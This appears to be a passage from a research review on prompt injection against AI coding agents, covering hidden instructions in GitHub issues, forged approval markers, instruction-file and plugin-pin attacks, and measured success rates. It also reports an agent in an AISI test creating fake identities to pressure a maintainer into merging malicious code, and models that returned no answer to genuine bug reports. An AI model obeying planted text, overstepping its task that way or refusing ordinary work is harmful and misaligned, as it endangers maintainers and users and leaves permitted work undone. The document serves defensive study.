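- Sixteen (37%) tried to hijack the agent for a side job. Eleven of these were near-identical issues that one account filed in its own repositories. They required any agent that took on the work to star the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the project before fixing the bug.
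- Eight (19%) tried to forge the agent's verdict. One told Microsoft's issue-sorting agent that someone had already reviewed the issue and that it should pass.

The 11 near-identical issues make up a quarter of all the attacks. Without them, secrets would be the goal of 19 of 32 attacks, or 59%.

The paper's list shows only one of the 43 asking for a harmful change to code. It involved a small game bot on Discord, a chat service. The bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent carry them out. One request for a new command also asked for code that would secretly give the requester a million points, and told the agent to hide that part during review. The requester apparently needed only access to the bot, not a GitHub account. The 11 near-identical issues also asked for code, but only for ordinary fixes. The paper doesn't describe the remaining four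 side jobs, so as many as five of the 43 could have asked for harmful changes to code.

Most of these attackers wanted credentials, which an agent can leak without being able to edit code. This counts against the claim that the ability to change code is what makes an agent valuable. But stealing a token may be the first step towards changing code, and the census can't show what the attackers would have done with one. Many of the agents also weren't used for coding, and an attacker has little reason to ask an agent that labels issues for a patch.

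Attackers with write permission have used it to tamper with thousands of repositories. In one campaign, attackers used 4,833 compromised accounts to put malicious commits into 8,093 repositories between 10 and 12 November 2026, according to Aikido Security figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). They first opened more than 61,000 pull requests containing a small file of notes, to test whether the stolen credentials could write to other people's projects. In 7,309 repositories, they then changed existing build scripts to collect passwords, cloud credentials and keys for AI services. In May, an earlier campaign called Megalodon pushed 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours, according to CPO Magazine.

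Attackers clearly value write permission, since they tested for it on this scale. But in the November campaign they altered code mainly to get more credentials, and they worked through stolen accounts, not hijacked agents. Their interest in write permission is well documented, but there is much less evidence that they seek to get it through coding agents.

### Limits of the census

The census covers only public GitHub, not private company repositories or other hosting sites, and its coverage of comments is thin. By August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% of the issue volume that the authors' own collection recorded.

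The census also counts only hidden text, so it omits injections written in plain sight and those in code, commit messages and instruction files. An attacker who wants an agent to leak a token has to hide the request, because no maintainer would approve it. But a request for a harmful code change can look like an ordinary feature request, which a coding agent is meant to carry out. The census may therefore miss a larger share of the attacks that exploit write permission than of the attacks on secrets.

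Some of the 43 attackers may be security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a test worked, and several targeted projects that pay rewards for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo counted them anyway, because these services can receive real secrets. They also found that the attackers' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack. An old account isn't good evidence of honest intentions. Datadog Security Labs' *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) describes campaigns that catalogue companies' repositories through "ghost" accounts, which are often years old.

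Twenty-nine of the attacks came from accounts with no association with the project, 13 from the repository owner's account and one from an account that no longer exists. None came from an established contributor. That fits the greater effort needed to become one, although a patient contributor would probably avoid leaving an obvious injection in a public issue.

The numbers are too small to show a trend. The complete four-month collection contains 15 attacks in June, 11 of them from the single account, then five, eight and four in the following months. The census counts attempts and does not measure how many succeeded, although one small model followed some of the attacks in offline replays. Old attempts can remain a risk. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one of the targeted projects had removed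 an attack.

### Markers that anyone can copy

Of the 2,281 findings, 1,519 come from 178 projects that coordinate their own agents through hidden notes. In one project, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden note with its name and the time, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the first claim takes the issue, and the others move on. Other notes record how far a task has got or which agent should take it next. The rate of such notes rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 10.1 per million in September.

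The notes are ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can post an identical one. A forged claim would only waste time, but in 10 projects Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a bypassed check. Suppose the invoicing library added a second agent that merges any pull request carrying an approval marker from the first. A stranger could then open a harmful pull request and type the marker underneath. The second agent would merge it, as its owners had set it up to do, without either agent having to follow a planted instruction.

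This would work only if the program reading the marker doesn't check who posted it. Nakibly and Babo didn't inspect the projects' code for such checks, and they saw no attack that copied a marker in real use. The closest was the false note to Microsoft's issue-sorting agent, but its author had invented the format. Forged markers are therefore still a predicted attack, but they are plausible because an attacker can learn the format by reading the thread.

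### An agent with no attacker behind it

All the attackers so far are people, or programs that people set up to attack. An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, was different. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

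In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Merging the code would have endangered the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded its installers, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). AISI found no evidence of harm.

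The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise by the intended route. But agents acted in similar ways in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that its actions affected real people, or how likely such behaviour is outside a test.

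Nobody had planted instructions for this agent, so it hadn't been hijacked, and filtering what it read wouldn't have removed the cause. To the maintainer, however, it was an outsider with a free account and a bad pull request. It had no write permission on the project, so a person had to approve its change. AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

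## How an outsider's text reaches the agent

Nakibly and Babo searched issues, pull requests and comments, but a coding agent takes in much more. While fixing the tax-rounding bug, the invoicing library's agent might also read source files, install a dependency, look up a tax rule on the web and query an error tracker. Outsiders can write to all of these, though some take more effort than others. How much they gain depends partly on how the harness labels their text before the model receives it.

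### Trust levels in the harness

The model's input is one long sequence, which the harness divides into messages, each with a role. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui et al., 2026) lists OpenAI's five roles, from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system role holds the vendor's standing rules. The user role holds the request from the person using the agent, the assistant role holds the model's earlier output, and the tool role holds whatever a tool returns, such as a file or a web page. Anthropic and Google use four similar levels. All three companies train their models to favour the higher role when instructions conflict, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

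A role records where the harness put a piece of text, which doesn't always show who wrote it. If the harness copies a stranger's issue into the opening prompt, the issue arrives at the user level, beside the maintainer's own request. If the agent fetches the same issue with a tool, it normally arrives at the tool level. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in real GitHub workflows and found outsiders' text copied into the opening prompt. They note that leading models increasingly resist instructions planted this way.

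### Issues, pull requests and the text a page leaves out

On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually write text in issues and pull requests. The agent reads this text when a maintainer assigns or labels the issue or pull request, or immediately if the project has automated that step.

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a simple formatting notation. When GitHub converts an issue into a web page, it leaves out any note marked as a comment, which is how the notes that Nakibly and Babo counted are hidden. The stored source, which a harness usually fetches, keeps these notes. Other text stays on the page but is easy to miss, such as a folded section or an image's description, and some characters have no visible shape.

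A maintainer can read an issue carefully, label it, and hand the agent a hidden paragraph that she has never seen. She could find it by opening the issue for editing, but few people would do that for an ordinary bug report. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a demonstration by Novee Security in which hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code on the CI runner. The vendors have since issued fixes. A harness can also strip hidden text before the model receives it, but this doesn't help against a visible instruction planted at the bottom of a long error log.

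A pull request has a title and description, which work in the same way, but it also includes commit messages, the short notes that explain each saved change. Li and colleagues found that the version of Claude Code they tested collected the five most recent commit messages when it started and placed them at the system level. If a maintainer started the agent in a copy of a pull request's branch, a stranger's sentence could therefore become part of the agent's most trusted input, even if the code was harmless. People can read commit messages on GitHub, but a reviewer who goes straight to the changed code won't see them.

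### The code under review

Outsiders can propose any code, comments or documentation they like. The agent usually reads these files through a tool call. The reviewer can also see the changed lines, but the agent may open older files that the reviewer has no reason to look at.

The Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline harnesses put a list of the project's file and folder names into the model's input at the user level before the agent opens anything. A file name can therefore carry an instruction even if the agent never reads the file. A reviewer would probably notice a sentence used as a file name in a small change, but might well miss one deep inside a large package.

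### How an unmerged file becomes the project's own guidance

Maintainers write instruction files to tell agents about coding style, required tests and security rules, so harnesses give these files high trust. Li and colleagues found that the files enter at the user level in Codex and Claude Code, and at the system level in Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code.

This becomes a problem when the file comes from a stranger. Suppose the invoicing library adds a second agent, which reviews every new pull request on a CI runner without waiting for a maintainer. The attack that Isbarov and colleagues describe would then go like this:

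1. A stranger makes a fork, adds an instruction file beside a plausible bug fix, and opens a pull request.
2. The pull request automatically starts the review workflow.
3. The workflow downloads the repository as it would look if the project had accepted the change. The stranger's file now sits exactly where the project's own instruction file would be.
4. The harness starts in that folder, looks for instruction files by name and location, and loads the one it finds. The agent hasn't yet read the proposed change.
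5. The model receives the stranger's text as the project's guidance, then reviews the stranger's code.

By the fourth step, the harness is handling an ordinary file. The repository's history shows that the file came from an unmerged pull request, but the harness doesn't pass this on. The model receives the text, perhaps with a file path, labeled as project instructions, just as it would receive a genuine file from a maintainer. The agent could look up the file's history, but it would first need a reason to doubt its instructions. Even then, the author's name on a commit is weak evidence, because whoever makes the commit can set it to anything.

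People can see the file in the pull request, like any other change. But the agent has usually finished by the time a reviewer looks, and rejecting the pull request doesn't undo what the agent did.

Isbarov and colleagues say these files load as "operator-level" instructions, above the text of a pull request. The roles that Li and colleagues recorded complicate this a little, because in Claude Code an instruction file and a copied pull-request description can both arrive at the user level. The role alone therefore can't explain why the file would be more persuasive. The difference probably comes from the surrounding text, which presents the file as guidance to follow and the description as material to review.

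An attacker may be able to give the agent instructions without changing the project's own instruction file. Codex loads an override file in place of AGENTS.md when both are present, so a pull request that adds one can displace the maintainers' rules. Gemini CLI also searches the folders below the one it starts in, so it can load an instruction file from several levels down.

The number of exposed projects is hard to estimate. In September 2026, a GitHub search by Isbarov and colleagues returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's ready-made agent workflow, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's. Many of these must be safe from this attack, because Anthropic's version ignores people without write access by default. The researchers also changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that pull requests from forks could reach the repository's secrets, so the setup they tested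 was less secure than the standard one. But two of the instruction-file attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, so the weakness isn't limited to GitHub.

The general problem was public well before these tests. In March 2025, Karliner described the Rules File Backdoor, an attack on the rule files that Cursor and GitHub Copilot read as project policy. It used invisible characters to hide instructions from human reviewers. Isbarov and colleagues point out that this attack relies on a file the project has already adopted, for example from a shared template, and that a developer is present when the assistant runs. In the pull-request version, the project hasn't adopted the file and the agent runs unattended.

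### Dependencies and their setup scripts

A dependency's author can put text in its documentation, source code, error messages and installation output. The agent reads this text, normally as tool output, while it works out how to use the package or why a build failed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, text planted in a library's files led Claude Code and Codex to run malicious code while they were checking the library for security problems.

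An outsider's text can also arrive at the user level instead of the tool level. When Claude Code opens or edits a file, it looks for an instruction file in the same folder and loads it at the user level. A downloaded package can include such a file, and the harness will load it even if nobody runs the package. A setup script can go further because it runs as code and can rewrite the project's own instruction file.

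People rarely see this text. Installed packages usually stay outside the repository, so a pull request that updates one may show little more than a new version number.

### Plugins, skills and a pin that didn't hold

Outsiders can publish plugins and skills, often through a marketplace. At launch, the harness loads each skill's name and short description. Most of the products that Li and colleagues examined load these at the system level. The harness loads the full text only when the agent decides to use the skill. The person who installs the skill probably reads the marketplace listing and perhaps the description, but may never read the full text.

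Red Hat (2026) warns that an attacker can plant text in a genuine skill to make the agent open confidential files or contact outside servers. The plugin setup it analyses also does not verify updates. A user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on its default branch at the time, which may differ from what anyone reviewed.

Pinning is meant to prevent this. Every commit has a hash, a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents. A marketplace can review one version of a plugin and record its hash, and the agent should then install only that version, whatever happens to the repository later.

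AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reported that four major coding agents didn't enforce the pin. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot requested the commit with the right hash but didn't check what Git returned. On some hosting sites, a repository's owner can give a branch the same name as a commit's hash. Git could then return the branch, with any code the owner had put there, while the agent recorded a successful installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a different naming ambiguity with the same result. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the remedy is a single check after the download that stops the installation if the code doesn't match the pin.

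This attack requires control of the plugin's repository, so not every stranger can carry it out. An attacker could publish a useful plugin and alter it later, or take over someone else's. Once the plugin is installed, the victim doesn't need to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). The faulty step therefore runs again whenever the marketplace moves the pin to a newer version.

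AIR told all four vendors in June, and their responses varied:

- Anthropic fixed the flaw that month in Claude Code 2.1.179. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that the release notes don't mention it, so a customer who reads them to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry.
- OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0 and listed the new check in its public changelog.
- Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its site already blocks branch names that imitate hashes. The researchers objected that Copilot also installs plugins from other sites, as ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports. Bitbucket is one that allows such names.
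- Google said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI, because it is retiring the product.

AIR has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are still good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR also built working attacks against all four agents, though this doesn't show that any criminal has used one.

### Web pages and connected tools

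An agent may search the web for an error message or fetch a page of documentation. The site's owner controls the page's text, and on a forum, anyone who can post can add to it. The text enters at the tool level. The developer usually sees the agent's summary rather than the page, and even someone who opened the page in a browser could miss text that is only in its source.

Connected tools are a less obvious channel. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link an agent to outside services. The operator of an MCP server decides what it returns, but that can include text written by other people. For example, an error tracker's messages can include whatever a customer typed into an invoice form. The maintainers may have good reason to trust the company behind the tracker and still receive a stranger's text through it. A developer can usually inspect what a tool returned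 in an interactive session, but when the agent runs unattended, the results may sit in a log that nobody opens.

Not all vendors accept responsibility for this channel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that a malicious MCP server could run code on a Windows developer's machine during login, without any planted instruction. Anomaly, which makes OpenCode, patched the flaw but said malicious servers were "outside their threat model". That position is defensible if developers connect only to servers they have vetted, but they need to know that vetting is up to them.

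### How low-trust text gains a higher level

The instruction file in the pull request is one example of what Li and colleagues call context privilege escalation. "Context" here means everything the harness assembles for the model. They describe each source of context by its content, role and scope. Scope is where the text applies: one session, every session in a project, or all of a user's projects.

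An escalation happens when content that an attacker controls in source A turns up, identical or nearly so, in a more privileged source B. There are two kinds, and one attack can involve both:

- Message-role escalation: role(A) < role(B). The model receives the text at a more trusted level.
- Cross-scope escalation: scope(A) < scope(B). The text lasts longer or reaches more projects.

For example, text on a web page might cause the invoicing library's agent to save a "useful note" in the project's instruction file. The web page's text enters at the tool level and lasts only for that session, but the note will load at the user or system level every time someone starts an agent in that project. SC Media describes a similar weakness in a Codex workflow that looks for duplicate issues, where a file created during one run could steer a second agent.

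Li and colleagues examined 12 harnesses: Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi CLI, Aider, OpenCode, Cline, Goose, Pi-mono, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. They sort the routes to a higher level into 16 types, which exploit different parts of the harness:

- Where it looks for context. The harness loads instruction files, skills, file names or commit messages from places that an outsider can write to, or that the agent itself can write to when planted text tells it to.
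- How it marks boundaries. Many harnesses separate pieces of context with tags made of ordinary text. Planted text can imitate a closing tag, so that whatever follows appears to come from somewhere more trusted.
- How it chooses between sources. An override file can displace the original, and in some products a new skill replaces an older one of the same name. Ten of the 12 agents could also rewrite their own configuration files when running without approval prompts. Claude Code and Aider still asked for permission.

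To find these routes, the researchers built a tool that reads a harness's source code and lists the possible sources of context. It then puts a random marker in each source, runs the harness, and intercepts the request to the model to see which role the marker arrives under. This confirmed 282 sources, and 183 of them (65%) entered at the system level. Pairing less privileged sources with more privileged ones produced 1,761 possible routes. The tool tested each route in two runs. In the first, it planted an instruction for the agent to copy some text into the more privileged source. For the second, it deleted the original instruction and gave the agent an unrelated task, to see whether the copied text loaded and whether the agent obeyed it. With GPT-5.5, the text loaded on about three-quarters of the routes.

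An outsider can't necessarily use all 1,761 routes, because some start from a configuration file or another source that the outsider would first have to reach. The researchers consider the number of routes they confirmed a minimum, because the tool used simple, harmless instructions and a skilled attacker could write better ones. Both points seem fair, and the second matters more for an agent that reads text from the public.

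OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and new releases of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline are meant to reduce the risk. Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a list of every source their harness loads, with its role and scope. A maintainer often can't find out which files her agent treats as instructions, so she doesn't know which ones to check in a stranger's pull request.

The table gives the usual position for each channel. Trust levels vary between products and versions.

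| Channel | Who can write to it | Trust level | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Usually anyone with an account, on a public repository | User if copied into the prompt; tool if the agent fetches them | The formatted page, without hidden notes |
| Pull-request descriptions | Usually anyone with an account | As for issues; commit messages can enter at the system level | The formatted page; commit messages are listed separately |
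| Code under review | Anyone who can open a pull request | Tool; file names can enter at the user level | The changed lines, but not always the other files the agent opens |
| Instruction files | Maintainers, and outsiders if the agent runs on an unmerged change | User or system | The file appears in the pull request, often after the agent has loaded it |
| Dependencies and setup scripts | The package's author, or whoever takes over the package | Tool; user or system if the harness finds an instruction file inside | Often only a version number |
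| Plugins and skills | The publisher, or whoever controls the repository | System in most products for names and descriptions | The marketplace listing, rarely the full text |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | Tool | Usually only the agent's summary |
| Results from connected tools | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text it passes on | Tool | A session record or log, if someone opens it |

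## How often agents follow planted instructions

For an attack to succeed, the attacker must get text into the model's input and the model must act on it. Published success rates range from 0% to 84%. Much of that spread comes from where the testers put the text, which products they tested and what they counted as a success.

### The same request in two places

The best evidence on placement comes from GitInject, the tool that Isbarov and colleagues built for their attacks on GitHub workflows. It creates a temporary repository, installs a real agent workflow, submits a pull request or issue containing the attack, and runs the workflow on GitHub's runner. A program then checks the repository for effects of the attack, such as a comment that contains a credential, before deleting it. For attacks that make a reviewing agent overlook something, a language model judged the review and the researchers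 checked every verdict.

Researchers tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacks aimed to steal a credential, get a bad change past a reviewing agent, list the owner's private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and the attack worked in 15. A combination counts if the attack worked on any one of the models tested, so 65% is not the share of attempts that succeeded.

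For credential theft and bad reviews, the researchers put the same request in either the pull-request description or an instruction file. In the review test, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, and the planted text told the agent that another team checked that kind of code. Claude reported the flaw when the instruction file was absent, but its review did not mention the flaw when the file contained the planted text.

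The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. The middle column also includes attacks through issues, and neither column includes the attack on the owner's bill.

| Model | Pull-request description or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
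| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models followed both requests when they were in instruction files. In ten of those 14 combinations of model and request, the request worked only in the file, and in the other four it also worked in the description. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both requests in both places.

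Those two were the newest models tested from their makers, so newer models may be getting better at resisting planted instructions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model in the test, followed the instructions in both files. The attack that runs up the owner's bill also worked on Opus 4.7 in all five runs and cost about $1.11 each time. That attack uses a very long pull request to keep the agent working, so there is no suspicious instruction for the agent to refuse.

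The workflow around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. On Hugging Face, another site that hosts repositories, text planted in the description got the agent to leak a token in all five runs, but the identical text failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that their Hugging Face agent trusted descriptions as much as instruction files, but they haven't confirmed this.

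### What five runs can show

On GitHub, each attack gave the same result on a given model in all five runs, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The researchers calculate that an attack that failed all five times could have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that worked all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6%. Attacks on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 could therefore still succeed fairly often, despite the models' clean results. Because the two ranges don't overlap, the evidence for a difference between a description and an instruction file is stronger than the evidence for either rate.

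The researchers also tested whether the results depended on exact wording. A model wrote ten paraphrases of each request for each location, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received each version once. All 20 instruction-file versions worked, and all 20 description versions failed. This suggests that exact wording mattered little, but the test covered only one model in one workflow.

### Why simulated tests mislead

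Running a real workflow typically takes one or two minutes and uses paid computing time, so many tests use a simulator, which intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with real workflows on 69 "attack channels", each combining one attack, one model and one task. In the real workflows, 14 of the 69 attacks worked.

| Simulator | Working attacks it missed | Failed attacks it reported as working | Agreement with reality |
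|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The two simulators that missed every working attack agreed with the real outcomes most often. Most of the attacks failed, so a simulator that always predicts failure is right about 80% of the time.

Simulated tests miss some attacks because a real runner contains things that a simulator doesn't. In one attack, the agent follows the planted request and looks up a stored credential. On a real runner, the lookup finds a credential left by the step that downloads the repository. In the simulator, the lookup returns nothing, so the attack counts as a failure even though the agent did what the attacker wanted. Simulated tests also produce false alarms because a simulator may let the agent send data to an outside server when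 the real runner's sandbox would block it.

GitHub's rules can also determine whether an attack works. The researchers tested a workflow in which Claude repairs failing builds, and planted text in a test's error message. In all five runs, Claude moved a release's version tag to an unreviewed commit, which would have delivered altered code to anyone using that version. Those runs came from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried again from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub withholds information the workflow needs when a change comes from a fork. In a simulator, this would have looked like a serious flaw that any stranger could exploit, but the attacker needs permission to push a branch.

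The 71.4% figure depends heavily on the choice of attacks, because six of the ten underlying tasks relied on something that exists only on a real runner. The researchers also point out that these simulators were not designed for CI runners. Even so, a low rate in a simulator is poor evidence that an agent on a runner is safe.

### Real attacks, replayed

Researchers wrote all of the attacks above. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks written by other people, which they had found in their census of hidden text, on five models. Each model received the issue or pull request as raw text, with a short description of its job and four pretend tools. The researchers recorded the tool calls in each model's first response but did not run them.

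GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models tested, followed the planted instructions in eight of the 43 attacks (19%), though only partly in one of them. GPT-5.6 Terra and the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 5.5 followed none. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort issues. This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to pick a small, fast model.

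Luna followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets, but none of the 16 that tried to give the agent a side job. Those 16 include the request for a million hidden points in a Discord game, the one attack in the census that clearly asked for harmful code. No model carried out that request, but this is weak evidence of safety because the replay stopped after one response, and a coding agent usually reads some files before it edits anything.

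The models sometimes resisted the planted instructions by returning no answer, which left the genuine bug report unhandled too. Opus did this in 22 of the 43 cases and Sonnet in 16. Some of these refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text. Sonnet also pointed out the injection in 24 cases, which is more useful to a maintainer than no answer.

No model followed an attack after the hidden notes were removed. The study's design made this nearly certain, because the census had collected only hidden attacks and the researchers didn't count an action if the same model took it without the hidden text. The result supports removing hidden notes, but it doesn't apply to visible instructions.

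### Attackers who can try again

A real attacker who fails can reword the planted instruction and try again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that rewarded people for doing this. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

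The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate was 2.51% in the coding scenarios, 4.82% for agents that used other tools, such as email, and 3.13% for agents that controlled a screen. The competition is one of the few tests to include altered code, since a planted instruction could direct an agent to add a backdoor while fixing a bug. The 2.51% combines these cases with others, such as running a harmful command or approving a bad pull request.

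The 0.5% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds because it is per attempt and includes every clumsy first draft. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. By the end, they had succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. One participant's template needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models.

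The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger filing an issue has to guess more, although a public project's workflow files reveal a good deal. But participants had only one turn to influence the agent. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and all of them date from 2025.

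Several AI companies with a stake in the results sponsored the competition alongside Britain's AISI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models in the contest, and staff from all three co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan AI, which ran the competition, hid the models' names so participants couldn't deliberately favor one company's models.

### What the user asks for

The victim's request can also affect the outcome. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting malicious code, rather than instructions, in copies of 20 real repositories. If the code ran, it sent a system file to a test server. The main experiment ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 1,920 times, with the agent allowed to run commands without approval.

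| User's request | Planted code ran and sent the file | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The planted code was in a build or configuration file for installation requests and in a test file for all other requests. An agent that runs the whole test suite will probably run the planted code, while an agent fixing a bug may never reach it. The low rate for bug fixes therefore doesn't show that the agent was careful, and the agent almost never warned anyone. Zhu and colleagues think agents are somewhat suspicious when they inspect configuration files but treat test files as something to run.

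The wording of the request mattered less, and attacks succeeded between 20.5% and 26.5% of the time. Very short requests were slightly safer. In one example, the agent ran fewer tests and so never reached the planted code. Written security rules increased warnings from about 10% of runs to 14.8% but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks. The warning often came too late to stop the code from running.

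The harness made a larger difference. With GPT-5.4 and no added guidance, attacks succeeded in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode. OpenCode also finished fewer of its tasks, so its lower rate may come partly from doing less. The same problem is worse for the 6.6% rate in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, because the study recorded no completed tasks in those 610 runs.

An earlier study, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), came to a different conclusion about user requests. It tested mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot with attacks placed in rule files, a kind of instruction file for code editors. The same 20 attacks were tried with five different user requests, and at least 15 worked each time. The two findings are compatible because an editor can load a rule file whatever the task is, while planted code does nothing until the task leads the agent to run it.

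The often-quoted 84% success rate comes from AIShellJack, Liu and colleagues' test framework. It has 314 attacks, each of which tries to make the editor run an unauthorised command. When Cursor chose its own model, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84% across five results. Copilot was more resistant. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate was 41.1% in Copilot and 76.8% in Cursor.

Several choices in the tests raised these rates. The researchers let both editors run commands without approval, and in the main test the user asked the editor to follow the poisoned file. They also counted partly completed commands as successes, although a manual check found that 89.6% of the successes were complete. Many of the attacks only collected information about the machine, and in Cursor these worked 91.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for attacks that sent data out. The 84% figure is good evidence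 that rule files were dangerous in 2025, but it isn't a current rate for either product.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

It is tempting to put all these percentages in order and conclude that agents have improved from 84% to 0.5%. They measure different things, however:

| Study | What happens after an attack fails | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Isbarov and colleagues | The same text runs again, five times in all | Attacks that apply to the model |
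| Nakibly and Babo | Nothing; each model gives one response | 43 attacks by real users |
| Dziemian and colleagues | The participant can rewrite it and try again | All attempts, including failed drafts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nothing; the planted code stays the same | Runs across four tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing; each attack runs once | Attacks in a prepared set |

A fixed attack uses text that someone wrote in advance, perhaps for a different model. If it fails, the tester learns only that this text failed. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to write a better version. A low success rate for adaptive attackers is therefore stronger evidence of safety, but the rate per attempt still understates the chance that a persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

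The measured success rate depends heavily on how the attacks are selected. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks as a fixed set, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5. The rates rose because the fixed set left out the failed attempts, not because the models had become weaker.

The success rate of fixed attacks also depends on which model they worked on before. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5, but attacks that had already worked on Opus 4.5 did so again at least half the time. A tester could therefore honestly report a rate of either zero or at least 50% for Opus 4.5, depending on the attacks chosen.

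The higher figure may be more relevant for the invoicing library. As with the IBM assistant, an attacker could practise on a private copy first, so the maintainers would see only the finished attack. That attack might still fail, for example if the vendor has since changed the model or harness, but it would have a much better chance than a rate per attempt suggests.

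## How planted text becomes a change in the code

Once the invoicing library's agent accepts a planted instruction, it treats the attacker's request as part of its task. The agent finds the right file, writes code in the project's style, runs the tests, corrects whatever fails and describes the result in a pull request. This pull request has two advantages over the same code submitted directly by a stranger: it comes from a tool that the maintainers chose, and it addresses a bug report that one of them labelled.

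The change still has to pass the tests and the review. After the merge, it waits in the default branch until a maintainer publishes the next release, and she will probably rely on the earlier review instead of reading everything again. What the reviewer notices depends a good deal on the form of the change:

| Form | Invented example | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed fix | The rounding bug goes away, but a new function runs commands from outside the program | Extra code beside a working fix |
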